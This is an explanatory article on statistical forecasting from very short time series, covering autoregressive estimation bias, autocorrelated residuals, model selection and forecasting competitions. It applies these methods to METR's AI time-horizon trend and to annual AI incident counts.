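# Forecasting AI capability and incident trends from very short time series

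## What makes a time series too short to forecast from?

A time series is a sequence of measurements of one quantity in order of time, and its length is the number of time points. Forecasting from a time series means estimating a later value from the earlier ones. Statisticians have studied how to do this with very few points since the 1950s. The same problem now arises in arguments about AI, where many forecasts extend a line through ten or twenty points, or a curve through a few annual counts.

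The best-known of these lines comes from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models. METR's 50% time horizon is the length of software task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the method, which estimates the horizon from a model's successes and failures on a large set of tasks that human professionals have also attempted. The recent trend in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) is based on eleven models, each at the frontier when it came out. Those eleven points matter a good deal to forecasting. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario "AI 2027", called METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", as quoted in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*.

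The other case is the annual count of incidents in the AI Incident Database. Launched in 2020, the database is an open collection of documented cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm. Human editors review each submission, largely from press reports, and decide whether AI played a large enough part. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) plots the annual totals from 2012 to 2025. They were below 100 a year until 2022, then reached 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. The series has only fourteen points, and nearly all the growth is in the last few.

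### Three simple models

Every forecast relies on an assumption about the generating process, which is the mechanism that produces the observations, including any randomness. With few points, a forecaster can make only a simple assumption. Here yₜ is the value at time t, and eₜ is a random shock at that time, with standard deviation σ.

The plainest model is a trend line:

yₜ = a + bt + eₜ

In a trend-stationary model, values scatter around a fixed line with level a and slope b, so an unusually high value does not help predict the next one.

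In a first-order autoregressive model, or AR(1), each value depends on the one before:

yₜ = c + φyₜ₋₁ + eₜ

φ measures persistence, which is how slowly a shock fades. After k steps, a share φᵏ of the shock remains. After five steps, about a third remains if φ is 0.8, compared with about 3% if φ is 0.5. For a growing quantity, forecasters often apply the AR(1) model to deviations from a trend line.

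If φ equals 1 the shock never fades, and the model becomes a random walk, here with drift:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + d + eₜ

Each value is the previous one plus an average step d plus a new shock. The natural estimate of d is the mean of the observed steps. These steps add up to the last value minus the first, so the values in between cancel out of the estimate.

### Logarithms and doubling times

All three models describe steps of roughly constant size, while time horizons have grown by a roughly constant factor. If H is a quantity that doubles every D years from a starting value H₀, then

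H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/D)

and taking logarithms to base 2 gives

log₂ H(t) = log₂ H₀ + t/D

which is a straight line with slope 1/D. The doubling time is therefore one over the slope. A slope of 1.86 doublings per year means a doubling time of 0.54 years, or 196 days, which is METR's figure for the whole period from 2019 to 2025. (With natural logarithms the doubling time is 0.693 divided by the slope.)

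Taking logarithms also makes the measurement uncertainties more similar in size. METR's 95% interval runs from 1.6 to 7.5 minutes for the November 2023 version of GPT-4, and from 170 to 729 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released two years later. The later interval is almost a hundred times as wide in minutes, but the two are nearly equal in doublings, at 2.2 and 2.1, so a line fitted to the logarithms can treat the two models as about equally well measured.

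The straightness of the line is a finding, not an artefact of the method. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) criticises METR's estimates for individual models but points out that release dates are not used to calculate them.

Small differences in slope greatly change a forecast. METR gives a doubling time for AI time horizons of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. If a model has a five-hour time horizon, its successor a year later would have a horizon of about 18 hours at the slowest rate, 34 hours at the middle rate and nearly 90 hours at the fastest.

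The estimated growth rate also depends on whether the forecaster uses a trend line or a random walk. The time horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, or about six and a half doublings in 986 days. A random walk with drift uses only those two endpoints to estimate growth and gives a doubling time of 151 days, while METR's fitted line gives 131 days.

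A fixed trend line and a random walk also call for different responses to a surprise. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes a forecast from January 2026, when the best model had a time horizon of about five hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 was measured at about 12 hours. A forecaster who assumes a fixed trend line would treat most of that jump as scatter and keep the year-end forecast near 20 hours. Under a random walk, the forecast would restart from 12 hours and, with the same 196-day doubling time, reach nearly 40. Which forecast is right depends partly on what caused the jump. An error in measuring one model does not carry over to the next, as the trend line assumes, whereas a real advance that later models inherit acts like a shock in a random walk. Cotra did not take the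 12-hour estimate literally because its 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

### Four sources of forecast error

*Prediction intervals too narrow* (R-bloggers, 2014) lists four sources of uncertainty in a forecast, and a longer series reduces some much more than others.

Even a forecaster who knows exactly what process generates the data cannot predict future shocks. The next frontier model will fall above or below the trend line no matter how much past data we have. More data only improves estimates of how large such shocks tend to be.

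Error in the estimated parameters is where length helps most. For a trend line, the standard error of the slope (its typical distance from the true slope) is

σ / √Σ(t − t̄)²

where t̄ is the average date and the sum runs over all the time points. New points at the end of a series increase their number and also lengthen the span, so the gain is larger than one might guess. Going from 8 to 16 evenly spaced annual points cuts the standard error by a factor of 2.8.

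Choosing the wrong curve is a harder problem. The last two annual incident counts were 233 and 362. Adding the same number of incidents every year gives 491 in 2026 and about 1,000 in 2030, while adding the same percentage gives about 560 and about 3,300. Both curves pass exactly through both points, so these counts can't show which is right. More data can do so only if it comes from dates at which the curves differ by more than the noise. If a forecaster has the wrong curve and never questions it, more data will only make the estimates of its parameters more precise.

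Finally, the process behind the data may change, making a curve that fit the past wrong for the future. Older observations then don't help and can make the forecast worse, because they pull the estimates towards conditions that no longer hold. Incident counts, for example, can rise because editors search harder, even if AI causes harm no more often. Atherton (2026), writing for the database, reports that it added 148 incidents between May and July 2026. Some were recent, others came from editors working through older reporting, and the batch included a concentrated set from Kosovo.

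### Short relative to what?

No fixed number of points separates short series from long ones. According to the textbook section *Forecasting very short time series*, the number needed depends on how many parameters the forecaster estimates and how much randomness the data contain. A straight line fits two points exactly, so there is no way to estimate the scatter around it. A curve with a bend needs a third parameter, so three points are also too few to estimate the scatter around the curve.

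Noise can matter more than the number of data points. Suppose the logarithm of a quantity follows a straight line for seven years. One forecaster has eight annual points that scatter around the trend by 0.1 doublings, or about 7%. Another has thirty points, evenly spread over the same seven years, that scatter by 0.5 doublings, or about 41%. The table gives typical errors (one standard error, on the high side). The forecasts are for three years past the end of the data.

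| | Eight clean points | Thirty noisy points |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the slope, doublings per year | 0.015 | 0.044 |
| Error in the extended line | 8% | 23% |
| Error in forecasting a new observation | 11% | 50% |

The thirty points would give the better slope if their scatter were less than about 1.8 times that of the eight. They would also do so with their current scatter if they were annual and covered twenty-nine years, because the longer span would reduce the error in the slope to 0.011. But one straight line would then have to fit all twenty-nine years, which is unlikely for anything to do with AI.

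Whether the same eight clean points are enough also depends on the forecast horizon, which is how far ahead the forecast looks. One year ahead, the typical error is about 9% if the trend line is the right model and 8% if the right model is a random walk with shocks of the same size, so the choice of model hardly matters. Ten years ahead, the errors are 18% and 41%. Both forecasts have a slope error that grows with the horizon, but the random walk also accumulates ten future shocks, while the trend line adds only one.

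### Confidence intervals and prediction intervals

Forecasters express these errors as two kinds of range, which are easy to confuse. Free Range Stats' *Forecast Combination* (2016) defines a confidence interval as a likely range for an unobservable parameter, such as a growth rate. A prediction interval is a likely range for a value that will be observed later. It has to cover both error in the parameters and future shocks, and ideally the chance that the curve is wrong or the process changes. Intervals from standard software often cover much less. According to Free Range Stats' *Why time series forecasts prediction intervals aren't as good as we'd hope* (2016), the usual intervals for time series typically account only for random shocks.

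METR's interval of 107 to 161 days around its 131-day doubling time is a confidence interval for the trend. Starting from a model with a five-hour time horizon, it puts the trend at 24 to 53 hours a year later. The best model at that point could fall outside this range, because individual models scatter around the trend. Cotra's January forecast for the end of 2026 was for the best model itself, with a median of 24 hours, a 20th percentile of around 15 and an 80th of around 40. Cotra did not use a formula to widen the range, but raised the median above the long-run trend because growth might have sped up.

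METR's interval is also narrower in scope because METR computes it by repeatedly resampling the tasks and the runs on them and refitting the line each time. This measures how much the result depends on the tasks, but not how much it depends on which eleven models happened to come out, and when.

### Time points and the measurements behind them

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes more than a thousand runs for each model on METR's chart, with six attempts at every task. That is a fairly large dataset for measuring how good one model is, but it still provides only about a dozen time points for estimating how fast models improve.

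METR's January 2026 revision made each point more precise but shortened the series. METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228, and the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. The number of frontier models with estimates under the current method fell from seventeen to eleven, partly because some older models were no longer available.

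Errors in the points do not always change the slope. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. A systematic error as large as the spread between people would move the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, yet the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation tried. The trend line is fitted to the logarithms of the time horizons, so multiplying every horizon by 2.3 raises the whole line by 1.2 doublings without changing its slope. An error that grows with task length would change the slope, and ErnestScribbler could not test for one such error, the possibility that METR gave harder tasks to stronger people. The risk is greatest at the top of the scale, where METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable on this suite. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues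 (2026) also say in the title of METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

More frequent measurements give a series more points, but they don't always improve the estimate of its trend. The OECD's incident monitor, which collects news reports automatically, has monthly figures from 2020, or some seventy points over about six years. If those figures scatter independently around a trend line, the extra points make the estimated slope more precise. But if they follow a random walk, the estimated drift still depends only on the first and last values, so the seventy points give no better estimate of the long-run growth rate than annual figures for the same period would.

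## Why do autoregressive models fitted to few observations underestimate persistence?

An AR(1) model lies between a trend line and a random walk, and its coefficient φ sets how much of a surprise to carry forward. Forecasters rarely know φ, so they estimate it, usually by least squares, which minimizes the sum of squared one-step errors. When observations are few and φ is positive, this estimate is too low on average, so the series seems to return to its mean or trend faster than it does. *Small Sample Properties of Forecasts from Autoregressive Models under Structural Breaks* (Pesaran and Timmermann, 2003) traces the study of this bias back to Bartlett in 1946 and Hurwicz in 1950.

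### Where the bias comes from

Suppose the forecaster knows that the mean of the series is zero. The error in the estimate φ̂ is then

φ̂ − φ = Σ yₜ₋₁eₜ / Σ yₜ₋₁²

Each shock eₜ is independent of the value just before it, so the numerator is zero on average. But the same shocks also affect the denominator. If φ is positive, a shock that pushes the series further from zero adds to the numerator and, by making the next values larger, to the denominator. A shock back towards zero lowers both. Positive errors therefore tend to have larger denominators than negative errors, which makes the ratio negative on average.

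Having to estimate the mean makes the underestimate worse. Kim and Durmaz (2010), in *Bias Correction and Out-of-Sample Forecast Accuracy*, point out that fitting an AR(1) model with a constant amounts to regressing each value's deviation from the sample mean on the previous deviation. The sample mean depends on every shock in the series, including later ones. A large positive shock raises the mean, so the value before the shock looks lower relative to it, and the data seem to show a low value followed by a rise.

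Persistence is underestimated even in independent random numbers, because deviations from a sample mean must add up to zero. If one of twelve numbers is 11 units above the mean, the other eleven are on average one unit below it. The effect is stronger in a persistent series, because a long spell above the true mean pulls up the sample mean, which makes the spell look smaller and shorter than it was. Fitting a trend line removes even more of the persistent movement, because the line can tilt as well as shift.

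### The size of the bias

The approximate bias for n observations depends on what else the forecaster has to estimate. The table also includes an example with twelve observations and a true φ of 0.8, which gives a shock a true half-life (the time until half of it is left) of 3.1 periods.

| Estimated along with φ | Approximate bias | Average estimate | Implied half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (known mean) | −2φ/n | 0.67 | 1.7 periods |
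| Mean | −(1 + 3φ)/n | 0.52 | 1.05 periods |
| Linear trend | −(2 + 4φ)/n | 0.37 | 0.7 periods |

Van Giersbergen (2004), in *On the Effect of Deterministic Terms on the Bias in Stable AR*, credits the first two formulas to separate 1954 papers by Kendall and by Marriott and Pope, and proves the third. Estimating a mean contributes −(1 + φ)/n to the bias, consistent with 1988 results from Shaman and Stine. Adding a linear trend doubles this contribution, and according to van Giersbergen, a quadratic trend triples it. With a quadratic trend, the average estimate in the example would be 0.22.

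The bias shrinks slowly as data accumulate. When φ is 0.8, reducing it to 0.05 takes 68 observations with an estimated mean and 104 with an estimated trend. *Model-based bias correction for short AR(1) and AR(2) processes* (Sørbye, Nicolau and Rue, 2020) gives the same bias, −(1 + 3φ)/n, for maximum likelihood, the other standard way to fit these models.

All three formulas leave out terms that shrink faster than 1/n, and they become unreliable as φ approaches 1. *Bias-corrected estimation in potentially mildly explosive autoregressive models* (Kaufmann and Kruse, 2013) simulated 10,000 series of 30 observations for each of several values of φ. At φ = 1, the average bias was −0.166 with an estimated mean and −0.309 with an estimated trend, while the formulas give −0.133 and −0.200. The formulas also somewhat underestimated the size of the bias at φ = 0.85, so the true averages in the twelve-point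 example are probably a little lower than the table shows.

When an AR(1) model with a trend was fitted to random walks of thirty observations, the average estimate of the coefficient was 0.69, which implies that half of a shock is gone in less than two periods. A forecaster who uses this model to choose between a trend line and a random walk will therefore tend to conclude that shocks fade, even when they are permanent.

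### Corrections and what they cost

The simplest correction puts the estimate into the bias formula and adds the result back. With twelve observations and an estimated mean, 0.52 becomes 0.73. That is still short of 0.8, because the estimate used in the formula was itself too low. Solving the formula for φ instead gives

φ = (nφ̂ + 1) / (n − 3)

which turns 0.52 into 0.80. But this also multiplies every random error in the estimate by 12/9, which raises its variance by 78%. Any raw estimate above 0.67 becomes a corrected value above 1, meaning that shocks grow with time.

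The jackknife reduces the bias without needing a formula for it. The version that Kaufmann and Kruse test splits the series in two and estimates φ in each half. Because the bias is roughly proportional to 1/n, each half has about twice the bias of the whole series. Doubling the full-series estimate and subtracting the average of the two half-series estimates therefore cancels most of the bias. With a dozen observations, however, each half-series estimate rests on only six.

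A bootstrap correction treats the fitted model as true. It generates hundreds of artificial series from the model, drawing shocks at random from the model's residuals, and fits an AR(1) to each. If the original estimate was 0.52 and the estimates from the artificial series average 0.31, the estimated bias is −0.21 and the corrected value is 0.73.

Andrews's (1993) median-unbiased estimator is the value of φ for which the observed estimate would be the median result. Medel and Pincheira (2015) explain the method in *The Out-of-sample Performance of an Exact Median-Unbiased Estimator*. For example, if a true φ of 0.8 gives a median estimate of 0.55, the method corrects an observed 0.55 to 0.8. If the observed estimate is above the median for a random walk (φ = 1), the method sets it to 1.

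Kaufmann and Kruse compared the jackknife and the bootstrap with two other methods. The Roy–Fuller estimator adjusts the least-squares estimate to make it approximately median-unbiased at φ = 1. Indirect inference simulates series for many values of φ and picks the value whose average least-squares estimate matches the observed one. The results below are for thirty observations, a true φ of 0.85 and an estimated mean. Root mean squared error combines bias and spread, so the standard deviations can be calculated from the other two columns.

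| Method | Bias | Standard deviation | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | −0.135 | 0.149 | 0.201 |
| Jackknife | −0.002 | 0.218 | 0.218 |
| Bootstrap | −0.028 | 0.160 | 0.162 |
| Roy–Fuller | 0.000 | 0.165 | 0.165 |
| Indirect inference | 0.012 | 0.145 | 0.145 |

The jackknife nearly eliminates the bias but more than doubles the variance, so its typical error is larger than with plain least squares. The bootstrap raises the variance by only 15% and Roy–Fuller by 23%, probably partly because both cap φ at 1.

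These figures are for a highly persistent series, which has a lot of bias to remove. Sørbye and colleagues tested their own simulation-based correction and averaged the results over true values of φ from −0.95 to 0.95. With fifteen observations, it cut the average bias from −0.080 to −0.0015, but raised the variance from 0.055 to 0.084 and the root mean squared error from 0.263 to 0.286. With thirty observations, it barely changed the root mean squared error. At fifteen observations, it corrects estimates above 0.5 to nearly 1, so it can hardly distinguish moderate from permanent persistence. Müller, Specht and colleagues, in *Bias Correction and Machine Learning in AR(1) Estimation*, found that the correction overfits series of 10 to 15 observations and proposed a version based on medians.

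Bias corrections also assume that the model is right. When Kaufmann and Kruse fitted an AR(1) model to sixty observations from a process in which each value depended on the previous two, the least-squares bias in one case was only −0.023, but every correction overshot, leaving biases between 0.030 and 0.056.

### Do corrected estimates forecast better?

A better estimate of φ may not give a better forecast. Kim and Durmaz tested two corrections on simulated series of 50 to 200 observations. One, recursive mean adjustment, subtracts the mean of only the earlier observations, so later shocks cannot affect that mean. The other, the grid bootstrap, is a median-unbiased method.

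With fifty observations and φ = 0.8, correction made almost no difference to forecasts one step ahead. Six steps ahead, uncorrected least squares had errors 2% to 3% smaller. At φ = 0.99, its errors were 15% to 17% larger one step ahead and 14% to 21% larger six steps ahead. At this series length, correction clearly improved forecasts only when φ was about 0.95 or higher.

Quarterly commodity prices from 1974 to 2008 gave a similar result. Corrected models usually forecast a little better, except for textile prices, which were the least persistent. For the overall price index, correction raised φ only from 0.950 to 0.969 or 0.975, depending on the method, but this lengthened the estimated half-life of a shock from 3.4 years to 5.5 or 6.8 years.

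Medel and Pincheira report larger gains from Andrews's estimator. For φ between 0.90 and 0.99 and series of 50 to 200 observations, it gave better forecasts than least squares in about 95% of their comparisons. However, their procedure, as they describe it, searched for the corrected value only between 0.01 and 0.20 below the true φ. Forecasters don't know the true φ and can't limit the search this way, so the results probably overstate how well the method would work in practice. Even with this advantage, at the highest persistence a random walk with no drift sometimes had errors up to 22% smaller. Setting φ to 1 is slightly wrong in those cases, but it avoids the error from estimating φ.

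All of those simulations used at least fifty observations, and none included a trend. *Forecasting autoregressive time series with bias-corrected parameter estimators* included a trend and found substantial gains from correction when φ was at or near 1, especially in small samples. So correction is most useful for series close to a random walk, but with a dozen observations, a forecaster can't reliably tell from the data whether a series is that close.

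### Point forecasts and intervals

A biased estimate of φ still gives unbiased forecasts under fairly mild conditions. Pesaran and Timmermann prove this with a symmetry argument, extending earlier work by Fuller. Reversing the sign of every shock in a history reflects the series about its mean. The estimate of φ stays the same because it depends on products of deviations from the mean, and these don't change when both deviations change sign. The forecast error keeps its size but changes sign. If the shocks are symmetrically distributed, the two histories are equally likely and their errors cancel. The proof requires a constant mean, but it still holds if φ changes partway through.

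This helps little when a forecaster has only one series and knows whether its last value was high or low. Pesaran and Timmermann also show that the model forecasts too low when the last value is above the mean and too high when it is below. Suppose the last value is 10 units above the mean and the true φ is 0.8. The best forecast for the next period is 8 units above the mean, but a model with φ = 0.52 forecasts 5.2. Three periods ahead, the best forecast is 5.1 units above the mean and the model's is 1.4.

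Prediction intervals suffer too. For h steps ahead, the variance of the accumulated shocks in an AR(1) model is

σ²(1 − φ²ʰ) / (1 − φ²)

Five steps ahead, the standard deviation of the forecast error is 1.57σ if φ is 0.8, but a forecaster using 0.52 calculates 1.17σ. Even if σ is known and the forecast is correctly centred, a nominal 95% interval would contain the outcome only about 85% of the time. In practice the interval is also off-centre, which lowers the coverage further. One step ahead, the variance is σ², so φ does not affect the interval's width.

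*Estimation Bias in the First-Order Autoregressive Model and Its Impact on Predictions* (2009) also found in simulations that the bias has little effect on point forecasts but does affect the coverage of prediction intervals. *Bootstrap prediction intervals for autoregression using asymptotically mean-unbiased estimators* (2004) found that correcting the bias substantially improves bootstrap intervals in small samples. Correcting the bias can therefore be worthwhile for the interval even if it barely improves the point forecast.

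### Trend lines through AI data

The trend lines that METR and others fit to AI data do not include φ. The bias can still matter because the residuals (the gaps between the observations and the line) may be autocorrelated, meaning that each one resembles the one before.

METR's series may have some autocorrelation, for three reasons. Later models may inherit an advance that put an earlier one above the trend line. METR also tests models on the same tasks, so models of similar ability may share measurement errors. And if growth has sped up, as METR's shorter doubling times for recent years suggest, a single trend line fitted to the whole period will leave a run of points above it, then below it, then above it again. But independent measurement noise and releases from competing companies would weaken the correlation between neighbouring points.

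Autocorrelated residuals make the usual standard error of a fitted line's slope too small, as Kirchner (1996) explains in *Data Analysis Toolkit #11*, a set of teaching notes on environmental data. Neighbouring points partly repeat the same information, so a series contains less evidence than its length suggests. The slope itself is not biased. For a residual φ of about 0.6 or more, the true standard error of the slope is more than twice the reported one, though the effect is smaller in short series. In simulations of 100 observations with no trend and a φ of 0.5, a test for a trend gave false positives about 30% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

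With few observations, autocorrelation estimated from the residuals is biased low, because the residuals are deviations from a fitted line. Using this estimate to adjust the standard error therefore tends to correct too little. Müller and colleagues warn that below about fifty observations, models with AR(1) errors tend to underestimate the autocorrelation and so give too many false positives.

Suppose a forecaster fits a trend line to twelve evenly spaced points whose residuals follow an AR(1) with φ = 0.8. The variance of the fitted slope is then 2.5 times what it would be with independent residuals of the same variance. The line also fits some of the drift in the residuals, so the usual estimate of the residual variance is on average only 36% of the true value. Together, these effects make the slope's true standard error about 2.6 times the one that standard software typically reports.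 The formula for a fitted trend gives an average estimate of φ of 0.37, and an adjustment based on that value multiplies the standard error by only 1.4, little more than half of what is needed. If the true φ is 0.5, the standard error should be 1.7 times as large, but the average estimate of 0.17 leads to an increase of only 17%.

As an illustration, take twelve models released three months apart, with a scatter of 0.5 doublings around a line whose doubling time is 131 days. The standard formula gives a 95% confidence interval of 116 to 151 days. Adjusting for an estimated φ of 0.37 widens it to 110 to 162 days, but if the true φ is 0.8 the interval should be about 97 to 201 days. For a model with a five-hour time horizon, the trend a year later would then be anywhere from 18 to 68 hours, compared with 27 to 45 hours under the standard formula. (These multipliers do not apply directly to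 METR's own interval, which comes from resampling.)

Kirchner describes several remedies, but most suit longer series. Keeping only widely spaced observations makes the residuals less correlated, but would reduce twelve points to four or five. Another method subtracts φ times the previous value from each observation before fitting the line, which again requires an estimate of φ. Taking differences between successive values avoids estimating φ by assuming it equals 1, which turns the trend line into a random walk with drift.

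With a dozen points, calculating the standard error for several assumed values of φ is safer than trusting a single value estimated from the residuals. A low estimate is weak evidence that the residuals are independent, because a true φ of 0.5 would often produce an estimate near zero. Even with independent residuals, an estimate of φ from eleven points would have a standard error of about 0.3.

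## How complex a model can a dozen observations support?

Each extra parameter, such as an autoregressive coefficient, has to be estimated from the same few noisy observations. It may bring the model closer to the true process, but the error in its estimate passes into the forecast. A model overfits when it is flexible enough to fit the noise in past data, so it forecasts new data badly even though it describes the old data well.

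### Bias and variance

The expected squared error of a forecast has three parts:

expected squared error = bias² + variance + irreducible error

Bias is the gap between the best possible forecast and the model's average forecast over all the histories the process could have produced. Variance measures how much the forecast changes across those histories because each gives different parameter estimates. Irreducible error comes from future shocks. More parameters usually mean less bias and more variance.

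A wrong model can therefore forecast better than the true one. Suppose a series is a random walk with drift d and shocks of standard deviation σ. A forecaster who wrongly leaves out the drift repeats the last value, and h steps ahead has an average squared error of

h²d² + hσ²

A forecaster who uses the true model has to estimate the drift from n observations, which gives

h²σ²/(n − 1) + hσ²

When a series is a random walk with drift d per step and noise of standard deviation σ, a model that omits the drift is wrong, but it forecasts better than one that estimates the drift if d is below σ/√(n − 1), or 0.30σ with twelve observations. If the drift is 0.2σ, the typical error four steps ahead is 2.15σ for the model without drift and 2.34σ for the model that estimates it. If the drift is 0.5σ, the first error rises to 2.83σ while the second stays at 2.34σ, so estimating the drift gives better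 forecasts.

The threshold σ/√(n − 1) is also the standard error of the estimated drift. Likewise, adding one parameter to any linear model with independent errors improves the forecast on average only if the parameter's true value is larger than its standard error.

A curved trend line has to pass this test too. For the same twelve AI models, released three months apart with time horizons that double every 131 days and an independent scatter of 0.5 doublings, a straight line extended by one year has a standard error of 0.42 doublings. Adding a quadratic term raises this to 1.15 doublings, or a factor of 2.2 in the time horizon. If the doubling time had really fallen from 167 days at the first model to 108 days at the last, the straight line and the fitted curve would forecast equally well on average, so the quadratic term would be justified only if growth had accelerated more than that.

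The faults of a wrong model are also harder to see in a short series. According to the textbook section *Forecasting very long time series*, real data never come from the models that statisticians fit, but the models often work well as approximations for series of up to about 200 observations. This is some reassurance for forecasts one or two steps ahead, but much less for distant ones, because a small error in the shape of a curve can grow quickly outside the data.

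### Minimum sample sizes

Some textbooks give a minimum number of observations for each type of model, commonly 30 for ARIMA models, a family that includes the AR(1), the random walk and models that also use past shocks. The statistician Rob Hyndman, in Hyndsight's *Fitting models to short time series*, sees "no justification whatever for the magic number of 30". In theory, ordinary estimation only requires more observations than parameters, but in practice a forecaster usually needs many more.

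The drift example shows why no single minimum number of observations works for every series. Reducing the standard error to half the drift takes five observations if the drift equals σ, but 101 if the drift is 0.2σ.

In *Minimum Sample Size requirements for Seasonal Forecasting Models*, Hyndman and Kostenko (2007) calculated the minimum number of observations needed for three common types of seasonal model and warned that reaching it does not ensure adequate estimates. For seasonal exponential smoothing, one of the three, the online textbook chapter *Know your time series* gives their minimum as nine quarterly or 17 monthly observations. Those numbers are one more than the number of parameters in the model, which include a separate seasonal effect for nearly every quarter or month. The model can be fitted with that many observations, but it may still be useless if the data are noisy.

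### AIC and the small-sample correction

A forecaster can't choose a model by how closely it fits, because an extra parameter never makes the fit worse. Akaike's information criterion (AIC) adds a penalty. For a model with normally distributed errors, and leaving out a constant,

AIC = n ln(RSS/n) + 2k

where RSS is the sum of squared residuals and k is the number of estimated parameters, including the variance of the errors. The model with the lowest value is the best candidate. In small samples the penalty 2k is too weak, so the corrected version adds a term:

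AICc = AIC + 2k(k + 1)/(n − k − 1)

The extra term matters a great deal with twelve observations, but with a hundred observations and k = 4 it is only 0.4. The last two columns of the table give the percentage by which a curve's final term must reduce the squared residuals to be accepted under each criterion.

| Curve fitted to 12 points | k | Extra penalty in AICc | Reduction needed, AIC | Reduction needed, AICc |
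|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat line | 2 | 1.3 | – | – |
| Sloping line | 3 | 3.0 | 15% | 26% |
| Quadratic | 4 | 5.7 | 15% | 32% |
| Cubic | 5 | 10.0 | 15% | 41% |

If the true trend behind a dozen observations is straight and the errors are independent, adding a quadratic term still reduces the sum of squared residuals by 10% on average. Selecting by AIC would keep the quadratic term in about 23% of such series, and selecting by AICc would keep it in about 7%.

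Hyndman ran an automatic ARIMA search on the 144 series with fewer than 20 observations from the first M-competition, a 1982 forecasting contest. *Forecasting very short time series* reports the number of coefficients in the chosen models, not counting the error variance.

| Coefficients | Series |
|---|---|
| 0 (white noise or random walk) | 54 |
| 1 | 73 |
| 2 | 15 |
| 3 | 2 |

The search stopped at one coefficient or none in 88% of the series. The older version on Hyndsight has 32 series with no coefficients and 95 with one, so this split is not robust, but the total is 127 in both versions. These counts show how little structure the criterion allows in short series, but not that the chosen models forecast well, since Hyndman did not compare them with later values.

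AICc approximates one-step-ahead forecast error, so it is a poor guide to forecasts several years out. It also can't be used to choose between a trend line and a random walk, because the random walk is fitted to the differences between values, and AICc scores are comparable only between models of the same data. Automatic ARIMA searches use a separate test for that choice, but the test has little power on a dozen points. If the residuals are autocorrelated, several in a row can fall on one side of the line and look like a bend, and calculating AICc as if the errors were independent makes it too easy for a model with a bend to score better.

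### Hold-out tests and cross-validation

When a series is short, a model can easily win a forecasting test by luck. The natural test is to hide the last few observations, fit each model to the rest and see which one forecasts the hidden values best. Hiding three of twelve points makes the standard error of a fitted slope 54% larger and leaves only three forecast errors per model. Even if those errors are independent, their mean square has a standard deviation equal to 82% of its expected value.

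A rolling test uses the data more fully. The forecaster fits the model to the first six points, forecasts the seventh, adds the observed value to the data and repeats. With twelve points, this gives six errors for forecasts one step ahead, but only three for forecasts four steps ahead. Each fit also uses only six to eleven points, so the test tends to favour a simpler model than all twelve could support.

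Leave-one-out cross-validation omits each observation in turn and predicts it from all the others, which gives twelve errors. But for a trend line, ten of the twelve omitted points have both earlier and later neighbours, so the method mostly tests how well the model fills gaps between observations.

Cross-validation can also be biased for autoregressive models. If the cross-validation error equals, on average, the shock variance plus the model's squared distance from the truth, the model closest to the truth has the lowest expected score. Lusompa (2025), in *A Note on the Finite Sample Bias in Time Series Cross-Validation*, explains that this equality holds only if the prediction for an omitted observation is uncorrelated with that observation's shock. In an AR(1), each shock also affects all later values, which stay in the data and help determine the estimated coefficient used to predict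 the omitted value. The prediction and the shock are therefore generally correlated.

Lusompa shows that cross-validation can be biased even when a model's errors are unpredictable from the past, a condition many researchers had believed was sufficient. The bias can differ between candidate models and so change which one is selected, though it disappears as the series gets longer. The proof does not establish the size of the bias at twelve observations. A trend line with independent errors does not have this bias, because past shocks do not affect the calendar dates that serve as predictors.

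One alternative is to leave out blocks of neighbouring observations, but removing the target and two neighbours on each side leaves only seven of the twelve points to fit the model.

### Forecasting competitions

A test that fails on one short series can work when applied to thousands. In the M-competitions, which Spyros Makridakis and colleagues began in 1982, entrants forecast series whose final values the organisers have held back. M3 had 645 yearly series with at least 14 past observations each, and M4 had 23,000 with at least 13. Entrants forecast these series six years ahead. Most series were longer than these minimums, and *Some forecasting principles from the M4 competition* (Castle, Doornik and Hendry, 2019) treats 28 observations as representative of the M4 yearly data.

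In the first competition, extra trend terms made forecasts less accurate. *The Simulacrum* (2026) reproduces the competition's average percentage errors over about a thousand yearly, quarterly and monthly series. Exponential smoothing forecasts from a weighted average of past values that gives the most weight to recent ones, and some versions also extrapolate a slope or a bend.

| Exponential smoothing with | 1 step ahead | 6 steps ahead | 12 steps ahead |
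|---|---|---|---|
| Level only | 11.2% | 24.1% | 17.5% |
| Level and slope | 11.4% | 26.8% | 26.5% |
| Level, slope and bend | 12.8% | 38.3% | 56.0% |

Adding a curvature term to a model with only a level and a slope adds little error one step ahead but more than doubles the error twelve steps ahead. Only monthly series extend to 12 steps, so errors can be compared within each column but not across columns.

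The M4 yearly results are less one-sided. *Framework for Comparing Accuracy of Time-Series Forecasting Methods* (Sekitani and Murakami, 2022) compared 31 methods on the M4 data. The measure here is the average absolute error as a percentage of the mean of forecast and outcome.

| Method | Error on M4 yearly series |
|---|---|
| Last value repeated | 16.3% |
| Smoothing, no slope | 16.4% |
| Smoothing, full slope | 16.4% |
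| Smoothing, slope that flattens out | 15.2% |
| Theta (smoothing plus half the fitted slope) | 14.4% |
| ARIMA, two automatic searches | 15.1% and 16.4% |
| Random forest (an average of many decision trees) | 15.3% |
| Two basic neural networks | 21.8% and 22.4% |

On the M3 yearly series, extending part of a series' slope gave more accurate forecasts than ignoring it, but extending the full slope did not. The *Monash Time Series Forecasting Archive* (2021) gives errors of 16.8% for Theta (which extends part of the slope), 17.8% for smoothing without a slope (the simplest method) and 18.8% for ARIMA.

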